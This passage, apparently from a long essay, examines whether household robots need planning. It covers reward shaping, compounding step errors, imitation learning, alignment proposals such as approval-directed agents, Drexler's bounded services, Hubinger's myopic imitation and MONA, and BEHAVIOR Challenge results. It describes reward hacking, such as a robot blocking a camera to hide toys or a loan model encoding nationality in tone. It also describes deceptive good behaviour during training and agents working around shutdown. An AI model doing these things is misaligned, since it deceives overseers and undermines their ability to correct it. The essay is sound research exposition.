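But the robot can act without looking ahead because someone else did so when computing F. The value 0.81 comes from starting at the finished chore and discounting back over the steps that lead to it, which requires knowing those steps. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) lists ways to estimate such a function for harder tasks: learning it from expert demonstrations, running a search, or computing it in a simulator. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that, for several learning algorithms, adding these rewards has the same effect as giving the learner F as its starting estimates.

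V\* also reflects the goal horizon of whoever defined the original reward. If V\* is higher in states where nobody can switch the robot off, an agent that maximises only its next reward will move towards those states just as a far-sighted planner would. So myopic training, which rewards only near consequences, offers little protection if those rewards already account for predicted distant ones.

In practice F is never exact. Sun and colleagues showed that if F is off by ε, a one-step agent can lose on the order of εγ/(1 − γ) compared with optimal behaviour. Looking k steps ahead lowers the limit on this loss to the order of εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 99ε for one step, 9.5ε for ten steps and 1.5ε for fifty. An agent can therefore make up for a rough value function with a modest amount of look-ahead, or for missing look-ahead with a good value function.

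Experiments can partly answer how much look-ahead a task needs if nobody supplies F. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied 155 video games, game levels and grid puzzles that researchers commonly use to test learning algorithms. They scored each action by the average reward that would follow if every later action were random. Always taking the highest-scoring action was optimal in about two-thirds of the environments, and in 80 of the 95 that a popular learning algorithm could solve. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the idea to tasks that involve chance.

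These agents still count distant rewards, since the random play runs to the end of the game, but they don't search through sequences of actions. I wouldn't expect the two-thirds figure to apply to housework, because a robot moving at random in a kitchen would almost never load a plate, so every action would score about zero. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their measure could predict how much it helps to add rewards for progress or to start from a policy learned from human data. Developers of household robots rely mainly on human data.

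### Why long chores fail even when the plan is right

If a chore has n steps and the robot completes each with probability p, independently of the others, it finishes the whole chore with probability pⁿ. With 12 steps at 95 percent each, this gives 0.95¹² = 0.54, so the robot fails at nearly half its chores. If the robot can try each step twice, a step fails only when both attempts fail. The success rate for each step then rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75 percent, and the rate for the whole chore rises to 97 percent.

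| Success per attempt | 12 steps, no retry | 12 steps, one retry each | 50 steps, no retry | 50 steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 89% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 95% | 54% | 97% | 8% | 88% |
| 99% | 89% | 99.9% | 61% | 99.5% |

A robot can retry a failed step without planning ahead. It has to detect that the plate is still on the table and reach again, which a behaviour tree does automatically. The success rates in the table assume that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, but if the plate slipped because it was greasy, it will probably slip again. If first attempts succeed 95 percent of the time but only half of the retries do, a 12-step chore succeeds 74 percent of the time instead of 97.

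The MoMaStage experiments show how quickly errors add up even when the plan is correct. Li and colleagues gave a simulated robot a correct 20-step sequence, written by a person, for tidying a house, but no way to recover from a failed step. In one version of the test, 41 percent of attempts got through the first 4 steps, 15 percent through 8, and 0.7 percent through 16. The last figure works out to a success rate of roughly 73 percent per step. Because the sequence was already correct, even a perfect planner would have done no better if it couldn't respond to failures.

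Detecting and repairing failures helped much more on a real robot than in simulation. On the hardest real tasks, which averaged 17 steps, no attempt with the fixed sequence reached step 16, while the system with recovery completed 6 of 10 attempts. In the simulated house, the same kind of recovery raised the share of attempts that reached step 16 only from 0.7 to 2.7 percent. About 80 percent of the remaining failures there occurred because the simulator ended an attempt, with no retry, whenever the contact force exceeded a limit. Ten real attempts is a small sample, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

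A robot that completes nearly all of its short tasks can fail 99 percent of its long ones even if it plans well, because a small chance of failure at each step adds up over many steps. A test of planning therefore has to record which step failed and whether the robot was attempting the right one.

Policies trained by imitation have an extra weakness, because one error can lead to others. Suppose a network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as the scene resembles its training recordings. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the robot into a situation that no demonstrator ever reached, and every later step goes wrong as well. A mistake at step 1 then spoils all T steps, a mistake at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is at most

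ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established this kind of growth with the square of the task's length. A policy that predicts twice a second makes 240 predictions in a two-minute chore. With ε = 0.001, the upper bound is about 29 bad steps, and it rises to about 115 for a four-minute chore. If one mistake didn't lead to others, the expected numbers would be 0.24 and 0.48.

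The usual remedy is corrective data. Trainers let the robot act, then have an expert demonstrate what to do in the situations it reaches, including the bad ones. Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms that train over several rounds of interaction. If the robot can learn to get back on course within a few steps, the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task. Recordings of perfect housework are not enough, because they never show how to pick up a plate that has slid under the table. This remedy also involves no planning by the robot.

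### Memory

Some failures that look like poor planning are failures of memory. Suppose a robot is in front of a full dishwasher with the door and the detergent compartment shut. If it has already added detergent, it should press start. If it hasn't, it should open the compartment. The camera image is the same in both cases, so a policy that receives only the current image has to act the same way in both and will sometimes be wrong. Better look-ahead wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the past. Storing one bit that records whether detergent has been added would solve the problem.

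Iovino and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with behaviour trees. A robot has to drive through a series of waypoints, and a condition checks whether it is at the first one. When the robot leaves for the second, the condition becomes false and the tree sends it back. Engineers fix this with a sequence node that remembers which branches have succeeded. Sutton and colleagues also let a skill depend on everything that has happened since it began, so that it can, for example, give up after 30 seconds.

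The state can also include memory. Klassen describes a grid puzzle in which an agent has to collect numbered flags in order before it reaches the goal. The right move from a given square depends on how many flags the agent already has, so the state includes that count. Ng and colleagues could then base the potential F on how many flags remained. Some entrants to household robot competitions have used stage tracking, which does the same for a known chore by estimating which part the robot has reached.

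The boundary between memory and planning isn't always clear. Brooks describes Toto, a robot that stored landmarks as a network of linked places. When someone pressed a button for a destination, a signal spread from that place through the links, and the robot used it to choose a direction at each landmark. Brooks stresses that Toto never had a complete path. But the spreading signal served as a route search, so I would count Toto as a planner with an unusual design.

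### When a robot has to look ahead

Reactive robots deal with mistakes by noticing them and trying again, which works only if the robot can undo the mistake. Trying again doesn't help if the robot has shrunk a wool jumper in a hot wash or thrown away a letter someone needed. A fixed rule, such as a ban on washing wool at 60 degrees, can prevent any mistake the designers thought of. When an action is both irreversible and new to the robot, the robot needs to predict the result, although it may only have to predict the result of that one action.

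Another problem is that subgoals can undo each other. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle with three blocks. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot that starts with "A on B" moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to put B on C. A robot that starts with "B on C" can do that in one move, but this leaves A at the bottom of the pile. The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B, and a robot can't work out this order by considering either subgoal alone.

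A household robot can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a one-armed robot has to pick up a plate, open the dishwasher and load the plate. If its behaviour tree puts "hold the plate" before "open the door", the robot picks up the plate, finds the door shut and puts the plate down to free its hand. On the next tick it is no longer holding the plate, so it picks it up again, and the cycle repeats forever. Swapping the two branches fixes the problem, so the robot doesn't have to think ahead if the person who orders the branches does.

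Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) worked out when such a fix exists. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, they asked which problems a neural network can solve by choosing each action directly from the current situation, without a search. Much depends on the problem's "width", which is roughly the number of finished subgoals the solver has to protect while it works on the next one. If a scene involves N possible facts, such as "A is on B", solving a problem of width k takes on the order of N^(k+1) operations. With 100 facts, that is about 10,000 operations for width 1 and a trillion for width 5.

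Block-stacking has a low width that doesn't grow with the number of blocks, so simple policies work for towers of any size, such as putting everything on the table and building from the bottom. Mao and colleagues think that no network of fixed size is likely to solve every case of Sokoban, a game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. They say the same of the general problem of planning a robot's tasks and movements together. Most dishwashers are probably closer to block-stacking, but a packed fridge, where one jar has to move before another can, is closer to Sokoban.

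A missed deadline can't be undone, and nothing visible changes when it passes. A chicken that needs 80 minutes in the oven has to go in by a certain time, but the kitchen looks the same after that time as before. A robot that responds only to what its cameras show will miss the deadline. A clock and a written start time are enough to prevent this if someone has already subtracted the cooking time from the serving time.

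Most of these substitutes stop working when the goal changes. The order of a behaviour tree, the potential F and the demonstrations all depend on the original goal. A value function for clearing the table doesn't help a robot prepare the room for a birthday party. But goals differ in how new they are. A robot that has learned to move chairs, wipe surfaces and hang things on hooks may need only a new order for these skills, which a person or a language model could supply in a sentence.

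### Three dishes at 18:30

A dinner brings several of these conditions together. Suppose a robot has to serve roast chicken, rice and green beans at 18:30. The chicken needs 80 minutes in the oven and 10 minutes to rest, the rice takes 25 minutes, and the beans take 10. A robot that started every dish as soon as it saw the ingredients at 17:00 would have beans ready at 17:10 and serve them cold. Counting back from 18:30 gives a timetable instead:

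| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 17:00 | Put the chicken in the oven |
| 18:05 | Start the rice |
| 18:20 | Take the chicken out and start the beans |
| 18:30 | Serve |

A robot with a clock and reliable skills can follow this without looking ahead. The chore lasts an hour and a half, but the only planning was four subtractions, which a person or a simple program did beforehand.

Then, at 18:05, the robot opens the cupboard and finds no rice. Potatoes would take 35 minutes and be ready at 18:40. Having someone fetch rice from a shop would take 20 minutes and cooking it another 25, so dinner would be at 18:50. Couscous takes 10 minutes, and starting it at 18:15 would leave the robot's hands free for the chicken and beans at 18:20. To choose correctly, the robot has to predict and compare the results of each option, which means looking ahead by up to 45 minutes.

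The timetable could have included a fallback, such as making couscous if there is no rice. This works for one missing ingredient, but if any of ten might be missing, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of available and missing ingredients, and a broken oven or an extra guest adds more. A simpler precaution is a fixed rule to check all the ingredients before starting. If the robot had discovered at 17:00 that there was no rice, there would have been time to cook potatoes or go to the shop, and almost any choice would have been good enough.

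The robot could also message the resident, who would need only a few seconds to reply "couscous". If nobody answers, the robot has to make the comparison itself, but its goal still doesn't have to extend past dinner.

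## Proposals for agents that do not look or care far ahead

Several alignment researchers have proposed ways to build AI systems that act well without pursuing distant outcomes of their own. Most of them had far more capable systems than household robots in mind, but tidying a living room is a fair test of their ideas. It takes many steps, the residents live with the result long after the robot has stopped, and a robot can easily make the room look tidy without tidying it.

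### Acting on approval

In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an "approval-directed" agent. The agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If a tidying robot of this kind finds a toy on the floor, it decides whether to put the toy in its box or push it under the sofa by predicting what the robot's owner would think of each action. It does not search for the movements that would leave the floor emptiest.

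Such an agent acts only on ideas that both it and its overseer think are good, so the less able of the two limits the quality of its decisions. This is a serious handicap in chess, where a strong program would have to pass up winning moves that its overseer mistook for blunders. It matters little in housework, because most adults know how to tidy a room. The advantage Christiano expects is that the agent's failures will be mild. A robot whose owner rates its actions carelessly will tidy carelessly, whereas one that skilfully pursued a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error.

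The overseer's ratings have to reflect how bad each outcome is. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, while the overseer knows whether it is sound. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a detour and −100 for a collapse, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so the agent takes the detour. A robot that is 99 percent sure a sheet of paper is rubbish faces the same kind of choice when deciding whether to throw it away.

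Approval-directed agents work best when the overseer is very smart. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* suggests building up to such an overseer in steps. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one that is smarter still. A robot doesn't need this bootstrapping to pick up toys.

### Services instead of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. In a household robot, one service might recognise objects, another move the arm and a third suggest what to pick up next. Developers would retrain these services centrally, using recordings from thousands of homes, so the robot wouldn't have to learn while it worked.

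Like Carlsmith, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of final goals would lead an intelligent agent to protect itself and acquire resources. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A robot whose job ends when the toys are in the box gains nothing from still being switched on next week. Training that penalises wasted effort would tend to remove any attempts to secure its future. Even a system with broad knowledge can have such a limited goal. Drexler's example is a translation system, which learns from enormous amounts of text about the human world but aims only to translate the sentence it is given.

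A task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The instruction "make the room as tidy as possible" is unbounded in the same way. A bounded alternative is "put the toys in the box by eight, then stop".

Drexler accepts that robots may need human-like experience of the world to learn adaptable physical skills, but he doesn't expect human-like life goals to come with those skills. He also warns that flexible physical action is riskier than a skill like proving theorems, because people could use robots that have it on a battlefield. Giving a robot a bounded goal protects residents from ambitions the robot might otherwise pursue, but it doesn't protect them from a person who gives the robot a harmful task.

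### Imitating a process that plans

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2021) proposes a myopic agent that could still do work requiring long-range thought. The agent cares only about its next action, not its consequences, and tries to match what some safe, far-sighted process would do. One candidate for that process is HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Running HCH directly would be infeasible, so the agent predicts its output.

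A tidying robot on this model would predict what a thoughtful resident with plenty of time would do next, and do that. The resident might leave the dining chairs out because guests are coming tomorrow. The robot may have to reason about the guests to predict this, but its aim is to match the resident's action, not to make sure the guests have seats, so it would have a long look-ahead but a goal horizon close to zero.

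Hubinger doesn't expect ordinary training alone to produce such a system. His plan requires a tool that can inspect a network and determine whether it belongs to the myopic class. Developers would use the tool early in training, before the network could deceive them, and then check that each further round of training kept it in the class. He guessed that the tool would be the hardest part.

### MONA

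*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns related ideas into a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and tests it. The method targets reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers wouldn't want. In particular, it targets hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would increase the reward without the others.

Suppose a developer rewards the tidying robot for every toy that disappears from a ceiling camera's view. The robot could push an armchair to where it blocks the camera's view of a corner, then sweep ten toys into that corner. Neither step earns any reward by itself, but together they earn 10.

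Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted sum of present and later rewards. If the toys vanish one step after the armchair moves and γ = 0.99, moving the armchair is worth 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so training reinforces it. MONA drops the later rewards and maximises only

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where rᵢ is the reward for step i and Aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much that step helps with the rest of the job. A person who sees no reason to move the armchair gives that step no approval. It is then worth 0, and training has no reason to reinforce it. The person doesn't have to discover the trick.

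Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current step's state and reward. That reward still includes the rater's approval, so the robot could gain by misleading the rater. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as pushing a toy under the sofa. If a resident left the armchair in front of the corner, a MONA-trained robot could exploit that too, because the toys would then disappear from view immediately.

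Approval plays much the same part as the potential in reward shaping. Farquhar and colleagues show that if approval equals the best achievable future reward, the agent likewise learns the policy that is optimal under the original reward, which in the living room is the armchair trick. The method's safety therefore depends on approval reflecting what a person can see the point of, even when that earns a lower score. If approval reflects how well an expert would finish the job after each step, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, and it can improve on the resident's own tidying one step at a time.

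### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small test environments. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made the coding step easy. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on thorough tests it had never seen. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and this instruction may have affected what it learned.

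In another test, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the forms. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without that information, and the same change barely affected its score.

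Camera Dropbox, the test closest to housework, takes place on a small grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. It is meant to score only once, because a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but it can score twice if it blocks the camera first. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the training optimised. With accurate approval, optimising one step ahead was enough for the agent to do the job properly, and longer horizons led it to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to succeed at all, but even with a lot of noise, at some horizon it did the job without blocking the camera.

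The relationship between horizon and safety isn't always so orderly. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which a one-step agent earns the maximum of 91, while a two-step agent gets −91. They therefore claim that MONA removes an incentive, but they offer no general guarantee. They advise against using it on current systems, because developers can usually detect and fix reward hacking in them, and present it as preparation for much more capable systems.

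In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reran the simpler version of the grid test's code. He checked the results of the neural-network version against data released by Farquhar's team, without repeating the full training. Ordinary training ended with 91.5 percent reward hacking and 7.7 percent intended behaviour, while MONA with exact approval had no hacking and 99.9 percent intended behaviour.

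Heath then replaced the exact approval with simple classifiers trained on examples to recognise good and bad behaviour. His best run again showed no hacking, but the agent did the job only 11.9 percent of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result shows how much MONA's usefulness can depend on the quality of approval, but it is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

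### How to approve a step

Basing approval on results can bring hacking back, but developers will be tempted to do it because results are easy to measure. In the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used its score as the approval. The model again learned to hack, writing summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy. A developer might similarly rate the armchair move by simulating the rest of the evening with last year's robot. If that robot would sweep toys into the hidden corner, the move would get a high rating.

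In the safest version of their scheme, approval depends on whether the overseer could finish the job more easily after the step. In a less restrictive version, the overseer judges whether the step looks useful for an agent that will go on acting, without watching what the agent does next. In the least restrictive version, the overseer lets the whole episode play out and rates the step by the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

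The size of a step matters too. Nobody could rate each of a chore's thousands of movements, but the chore may have only 20 subtasks, such as "put the blocks in the box". Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, provided the system cannot do unacceptable harm within it. If "tidy the room" were a single step, the robot could hide toys during it.

Most household robot policies learn by imitation, so they have no long-term reward for MONA to shorten. The method would become relevant if developers increasingly trained robots on the outcomes of whole chores.

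### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Cutting off later rewards makes the training myopic, but the trained agent may still care about later rewards. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses the term myopic cognition for an agent that itself cares only about the current episode, and illustrates the difference with a button. Pressing the button earns the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent with myopic cognition should press it. An agent that doesn't press it gives up reward now for more later, as a deceptive system does when it behaves well during training in order to pursue its own goals afterwards.

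Myopia can lead a household robot to make bad choices. Suppose the robot gets a reward of +1 tonight for cramming everything into a cupboard, and −10 tomorrow when someone opens the door and it all falls out. A robot that considers only tonight's reward will cram the cupboard. MONA can correct this if the overseer foresees the mess and gives cramming an approval below −1.

An agent might refuse to press the button even if it cares only about the current episode. If the agents in successive episodes reason alike, each can conclude that its predecessor made the same choice. When they all press, each gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, which leaves it with −9 instead of the 0 it would get if none pressed. Each therefore has a selfish reason not to press. In another version, pressing takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that isn't sure what step it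 has reached will not press if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is past that point. An agent could also have the goal of never pressing the button, which involves no concern for the future.

This reasoning seems far beyond a skill policy that produces one second of movement, though a frontier language model used as the planner might be capable of it. Developers could test for it by linking the cleaning sessions in a simulated home, so that shortcuts in one made the next harder. But a robot that packed the cupboard neatly in such a test might only be copying the people who demonstrated the chore, and developers couldn't tell from the test alone whether it cared about later sessions.

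### Does persistence amount to having goals?

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, thinks that being able to do long-horizon tasks is more or less the same thing as having goals. His argument concerns work such as novel, large-scale engineering, where unexpected obstacles keep coming up. A system that succeeds anyway must keep returning to its target whatever happens, and Soares calls this "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense. An ordinary blender does not want to blend apples in this sense, but the description would start to fit a blender that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. He adds that the target need not be the one the developers intended, and that a person trying to switch the system off would be one more obstacle.

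By this definition, a behaviour tree that reopens the dishwasher whenever a child shuts it already wants something, to a very small degree. But it can respond only to the obstacles its programmer listed, and a resident reaching for the off switch isn't one of them. This narrow persistence can be enough for chores whose usual obstacles are known in advance. Soares's argument is stronger when the obstacles are too varied to list, because the robot then needs a general ability to get around surprises, and it could use that ability to get around people too.

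Developers can limit this by making the robot stop and ask when it meets something unfamiliar. Drexler thinks asking will often be easy, since a system may know that people care about something without knowing what they would decide. For example, a robot can ask whether to keep a child's drawing if it knows only that drawings tend to matter to people. But every question takes some of a resident's time, so manufacturers will have a commercial reason to build robots that ask less and work around unfamiliar things more often.

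### Where the foresight goes

In the discussion below Hubinger's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objected that a plan with carefully chosen distant effects can only come from reasoning about distant effects. If the imitating agent doesn't do that reasoning, he argued, the process it imitates must. John Wentworth, another researcher, similarly argued that some problems inherently need long time horizons, whoever solves them. Hubinger agreed that the reasoning has to happen but denied that the system doing it has to care about the result.

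Another commenter argued to Hubinger that a good enough imitation of a powerful planner would copy any tendency to deceive, while a poor imitation would lose the useful planning too. Hubinger answered that he would choose a process to imitate that wouldn't deceive anyone. Yudkowsky replied that imperfect imitations would become dangerous when people relied on them for vast amounts of work. Richard Ngo asked why a network trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to plan like HCH anyway. Hubinger conceded that training on imitation alone would probably produce the wrong goals, which is why his plan depends on inspecting the network.

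For an ordinary household, leaving the foresight to the overseer is mostly an advantage. Residents already plan their own evenings, and a robot that relies on their plans adds no new far-sighted agent to the home. But if a learned model replaces the resident as overseer, that model may itself learn to plan, because it may have to work out a step's distant effects to predict whether a sensible person would approve of it. Christiano suggested that an agent could also choose its internal computations by approval, though he proposed this as a research direction, not as a tested design. Recognising familiar situations should be enough for simpler judgements, such as whether a toy belongs in a box.

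### Short-term goals and the pressure to lengthen them

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI's advantage over people will be greatest in short-term, well-defined decisions, because the world is too chaotic for extra intelligence to help as much with long-range strategy. A company could have separate AI systems propose a feature, write the code and test it. Each would have a simple target that people understand, such as a faster website, and people would stay in charge of strategy. This arrangement seems to suit housework even better than software, since most chores end within hours and residents can see the result.

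Christiano agreed with much of this, and thought that deliberately building narrow systems could postpone serious alignment problems considerably. He was unconvinced by their supporting argument that chief executives don't have the highest measured intelligence, because executives are still quite smart and also rely on experience. His main disagreement was that systems could end up with long-term goals that their developers never wanted.

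Christiano's first route to long-term goals begins with tampering. Suppose developers reward the robot for how the room looks at eight o'clock, and it learns to push toys under the sofa. When someone moves the sofa on Saturday and finds the toys, the developers label those evenings as failures and train on them. This could teach the robot not to hide toys, but it could also teach it to hide them where nobody will look before the next round of training. The developers, who wanted a robot with a one-evening goal, would then have selected for one that takes Saturday into account. Christiano gives the example of a population in which 95 percent of systems have short-term goals and 5 percent have long-term ones. If all the short-term systems tamper when they can and get caught, only the other 5 percent survive. He put the chance of tampering becoming a significant problem with roughly current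 methods at about 40 percent, which he called a wild guess.

The other route is deception during training. A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to perform well, because this keeps training from changing the goal. Good performance can't distinguish it from a system whose only goal is to do the task. Christiano estimated about a 25 percent chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

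Barak and Edelman's side of the discussion replied that tampering would hurt the businesses that used such systems, so those businesses would have a strong reason to deal with it properly. Others feared that companies would do only enough to stop the visible failures. The first argument is somewhat convincing for household robots, because the person who finds the toys is also the customer. It is less convincing for damage that appears months later, such as a blocked drain, because the owner may never connect it with the robot.

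### When looking is enough

How well these proposals work in a home depends largely on what a person has to know in order to approve a step.

| Request | A step that needs approval | What the person has to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the toys in the box" | Dropping a toy car into the box | Nothing that isn't already visible |
| "Wash the jumpers" | Choosing a 60-degree programme | What an hour of heat does to wool |
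| "Get the spare room ready for my mother" | Pushing the bed against the wall | Whether she can get out on the other side at night |
| "Keep the house in order" | Throwing out a pile of old letters | Whether anyone will want one of them next year |

The objections are much weaker for chores involving toys and plates, because an overseer can judge the result at a glance. This takes hardly any foresight, so little planning has to shift from the robot to the overseer. When something goes wrong, the robot can manage with a short list of remedies. It could still hide toys, but a second camera or a look under the sofa would reveal this without any need for prediction.

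With the spare room, the person approving has to do some of the planning. Drexler notes the same contrast between self-driving cars, where the criteria for approval may be relatively straightforward, and tasks with broad effects on human affairs, where they may be intractable. One remedy is to split the vague request into bounded jobs, each with its own end. A language model could propose changing the sheets, clearing the chair and moving the bed, and the resident could approve or correct the list in a few seconds. The resident would still have to notice what the list left out, such as a lamp within reach of the bed.

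Every version of the idea has trouble with an instruction like "Keep the house in order". If the resident thinks through each decision, the robot saves much less work. If a learned model does so instead, it needs the kind of foresight that the proposals were meant to keep out of the machine. The overseer could also disapprove of anything whose effects are unclear. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that this restricts an agent to actions with immediate benefits that are easy to explain, and so makes it less competitive. The restriction would be crippling for a company's chief executive, but a household robot would just leave some tasks, such as sorting the letters on the table, for someone to do at the weekend.

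## Benchmark results of household policies that have no planner

Some of the best measurements of how much housework a robot can finish without a planner come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest that Stanford researchers run in simulated homes. Several of the leading entries in 2025 and 2026 had no component that planned a sequence of steps. They learned from human demonstrations and chose their movements a second or two at a time.

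### How the contest works

Stanford's *2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2025), the first edition, had 50 chores and 10,000 demonstrations. The *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* doubled both numbers and raised the number of homes from three to seven. The chores range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. People recorded 200 demonstrations of each chore, nearly 20 hours' worth, by steering the simulated robot. The robot has a wheeled base, a torso that bends, and two arms with grippers. It relies on a head camera, two wrist cameras and its own joint readings.

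The people who recorded the demonstrations took an average of 6.6 minutes per chore in 2025 and 5.9 minutes in 2026. An attempt could last up to twice the average human time for that chore in 2025, and one and a half times in 2026. The official test used the same chores that people had demonstrated, but with object arrangements that the organisers had kept private, 10 per chore in 2025 and 20 in 2026.

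Each chore has a list of goal conditions, such as "the plate is in the sink". The Q-score of an attempt is

Q = goal conditions met / goal conditions in the chore

and a team's score is the average over attempts and chores. Full-task success is stricter and counts only the attempts that meet every condition. A robot that puts four of five toys in the box scores 0.8 but has not finished the chore. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks teams by Q-score because partial credit gives a smoother comparison, and this choice can change the order. On the public test arrangements in 2025, a Beijing company's entry finished 14 percent of its attempts and the eventual winner only 11.2 percent, but the winner had the higher Q-score, 0.261 against 0.194.

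### The 2025 winner, part by part

An independent team, Robot Learning Collective, won the 2025 contest with a Q-score of 0.260 and completed the full task in 62 of 500 attempts (12.4 percent). NVIDIA's entry came second with 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The team started from π0.5 and replaced its text instruction with a learned label for each of the 50 chores. Each label is a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network, so the label for loading a car can hold whatever helps the network load cars. There are no labels for other chores, so nobody can ask the robot to do a new one, and the design makes open-ended planning impossible.

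The team next added stage tracking, which separates moments of a chore that look alike in the camera images. They cut every demonstration into 5 to 15 stages of equal length and trained the network to predict the current stage from the images and the label. Single predictions are unreliable, so the system takes a vote over recent ones before changing stage. The network then receives the winning stage as an extra input. "Stage 3 of 10" only means that the robot is between 20 and 30 percent of the way through, and the tracker cannot reorder the stages or add new ones.

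The demonstrations contained only successes, so none showed anyone reopening an empty gripper. As a result, when the robot missed an object, it closed its gripper and did not try again. The team added a hand-written rule to open the gripper whenever it was completely closed, and the robot then usually made another attempt. Training on all 50 chores together also helped a little. Networks trained on a single chore never recovered from a mistake, while the one trained on all of them could sometimes pick up a dropped object with a movement it had learned in a different chore. The team lacked the computing budget to test each addition separately, so how much each one contributed to the score is unknown.

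### Why the robots failed

Robot Learning Collective labelled the causes of failure on 15 of the 50 chores and warned that the labels were subjective. The chores that the robot never finished usually contained one difficult step. Some of these steps needed so much precision that even the people steering the robot often failed at them. Others needed a careful sequence of actions that the network could not quite carry out.

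Chore length did not appear to be a fundamental obstacle. The robot fully completed long chores less often than short ones because they have more steps, but it could still make partial progress, as expected if each step carries its own small risk of failure. If long chores had required foresight that the robot lacked, its progress would more likely have stopped where that foresight was needed, however good its grasps were.

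In 2026 the team, with new members, compared the failures of the old and new systems on ten chores, with ten attempts at each (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*). When an attempt had several causes of failure, the team divided it equally among them. Full success rose from 20 percent with the old system to 36 percent with the new one.

| Cause of failure | Attempts in 2025 | Attempts in 2026 |
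|---|---|---|
| Poor dexterity, such as missing a grasp | 29.8 | 32.2 |
| Wrong order of steps | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| The robot fell over | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| The robot got stuck | 2.8 | 0 |

A planner would most obviously help prevent steps from being done in the wrong order, an error that accounted for about a tenth of the failures in 2026. Larchenko and colleagues traced many of the 2025 cases to training demonstrations in which people had often kept moving after finishing the chore, which taught the network to stop working too early. The 2026 system was not trained on these extra seconds, and ordering errors fell by half without a planner. Better stages may also have contributed to the drop.

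One of the remaining problems is that a robot that has skipped a step can arrive at a closed fridge with both hands full, and no demonstration shows how to continue from there. A planner that told it to put something down first would probably help. When packing books into a box, the robot sometimes reached for the books before it had positioned the box, although the tracker had identified the stage correctly. The robot might not have followed a correct instruction from a planner either. In a few other failures, the robot needed to do something that isn't obvious from the scene, such as putting down a knife held by the blade and picking it up by the handle.

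These counts may understate the need for planning, because an early failure hides any later one. If the robot drops the first plate and never recovers, the attempt ends before any step that requires planning. Larchenko and colleagues saw a similar effect with dexterity failures, whose count stayed high partly because more attempts reached the difficult grasps. Ordering errors could become more common again once robots have better hands.

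### One network for 100 chores

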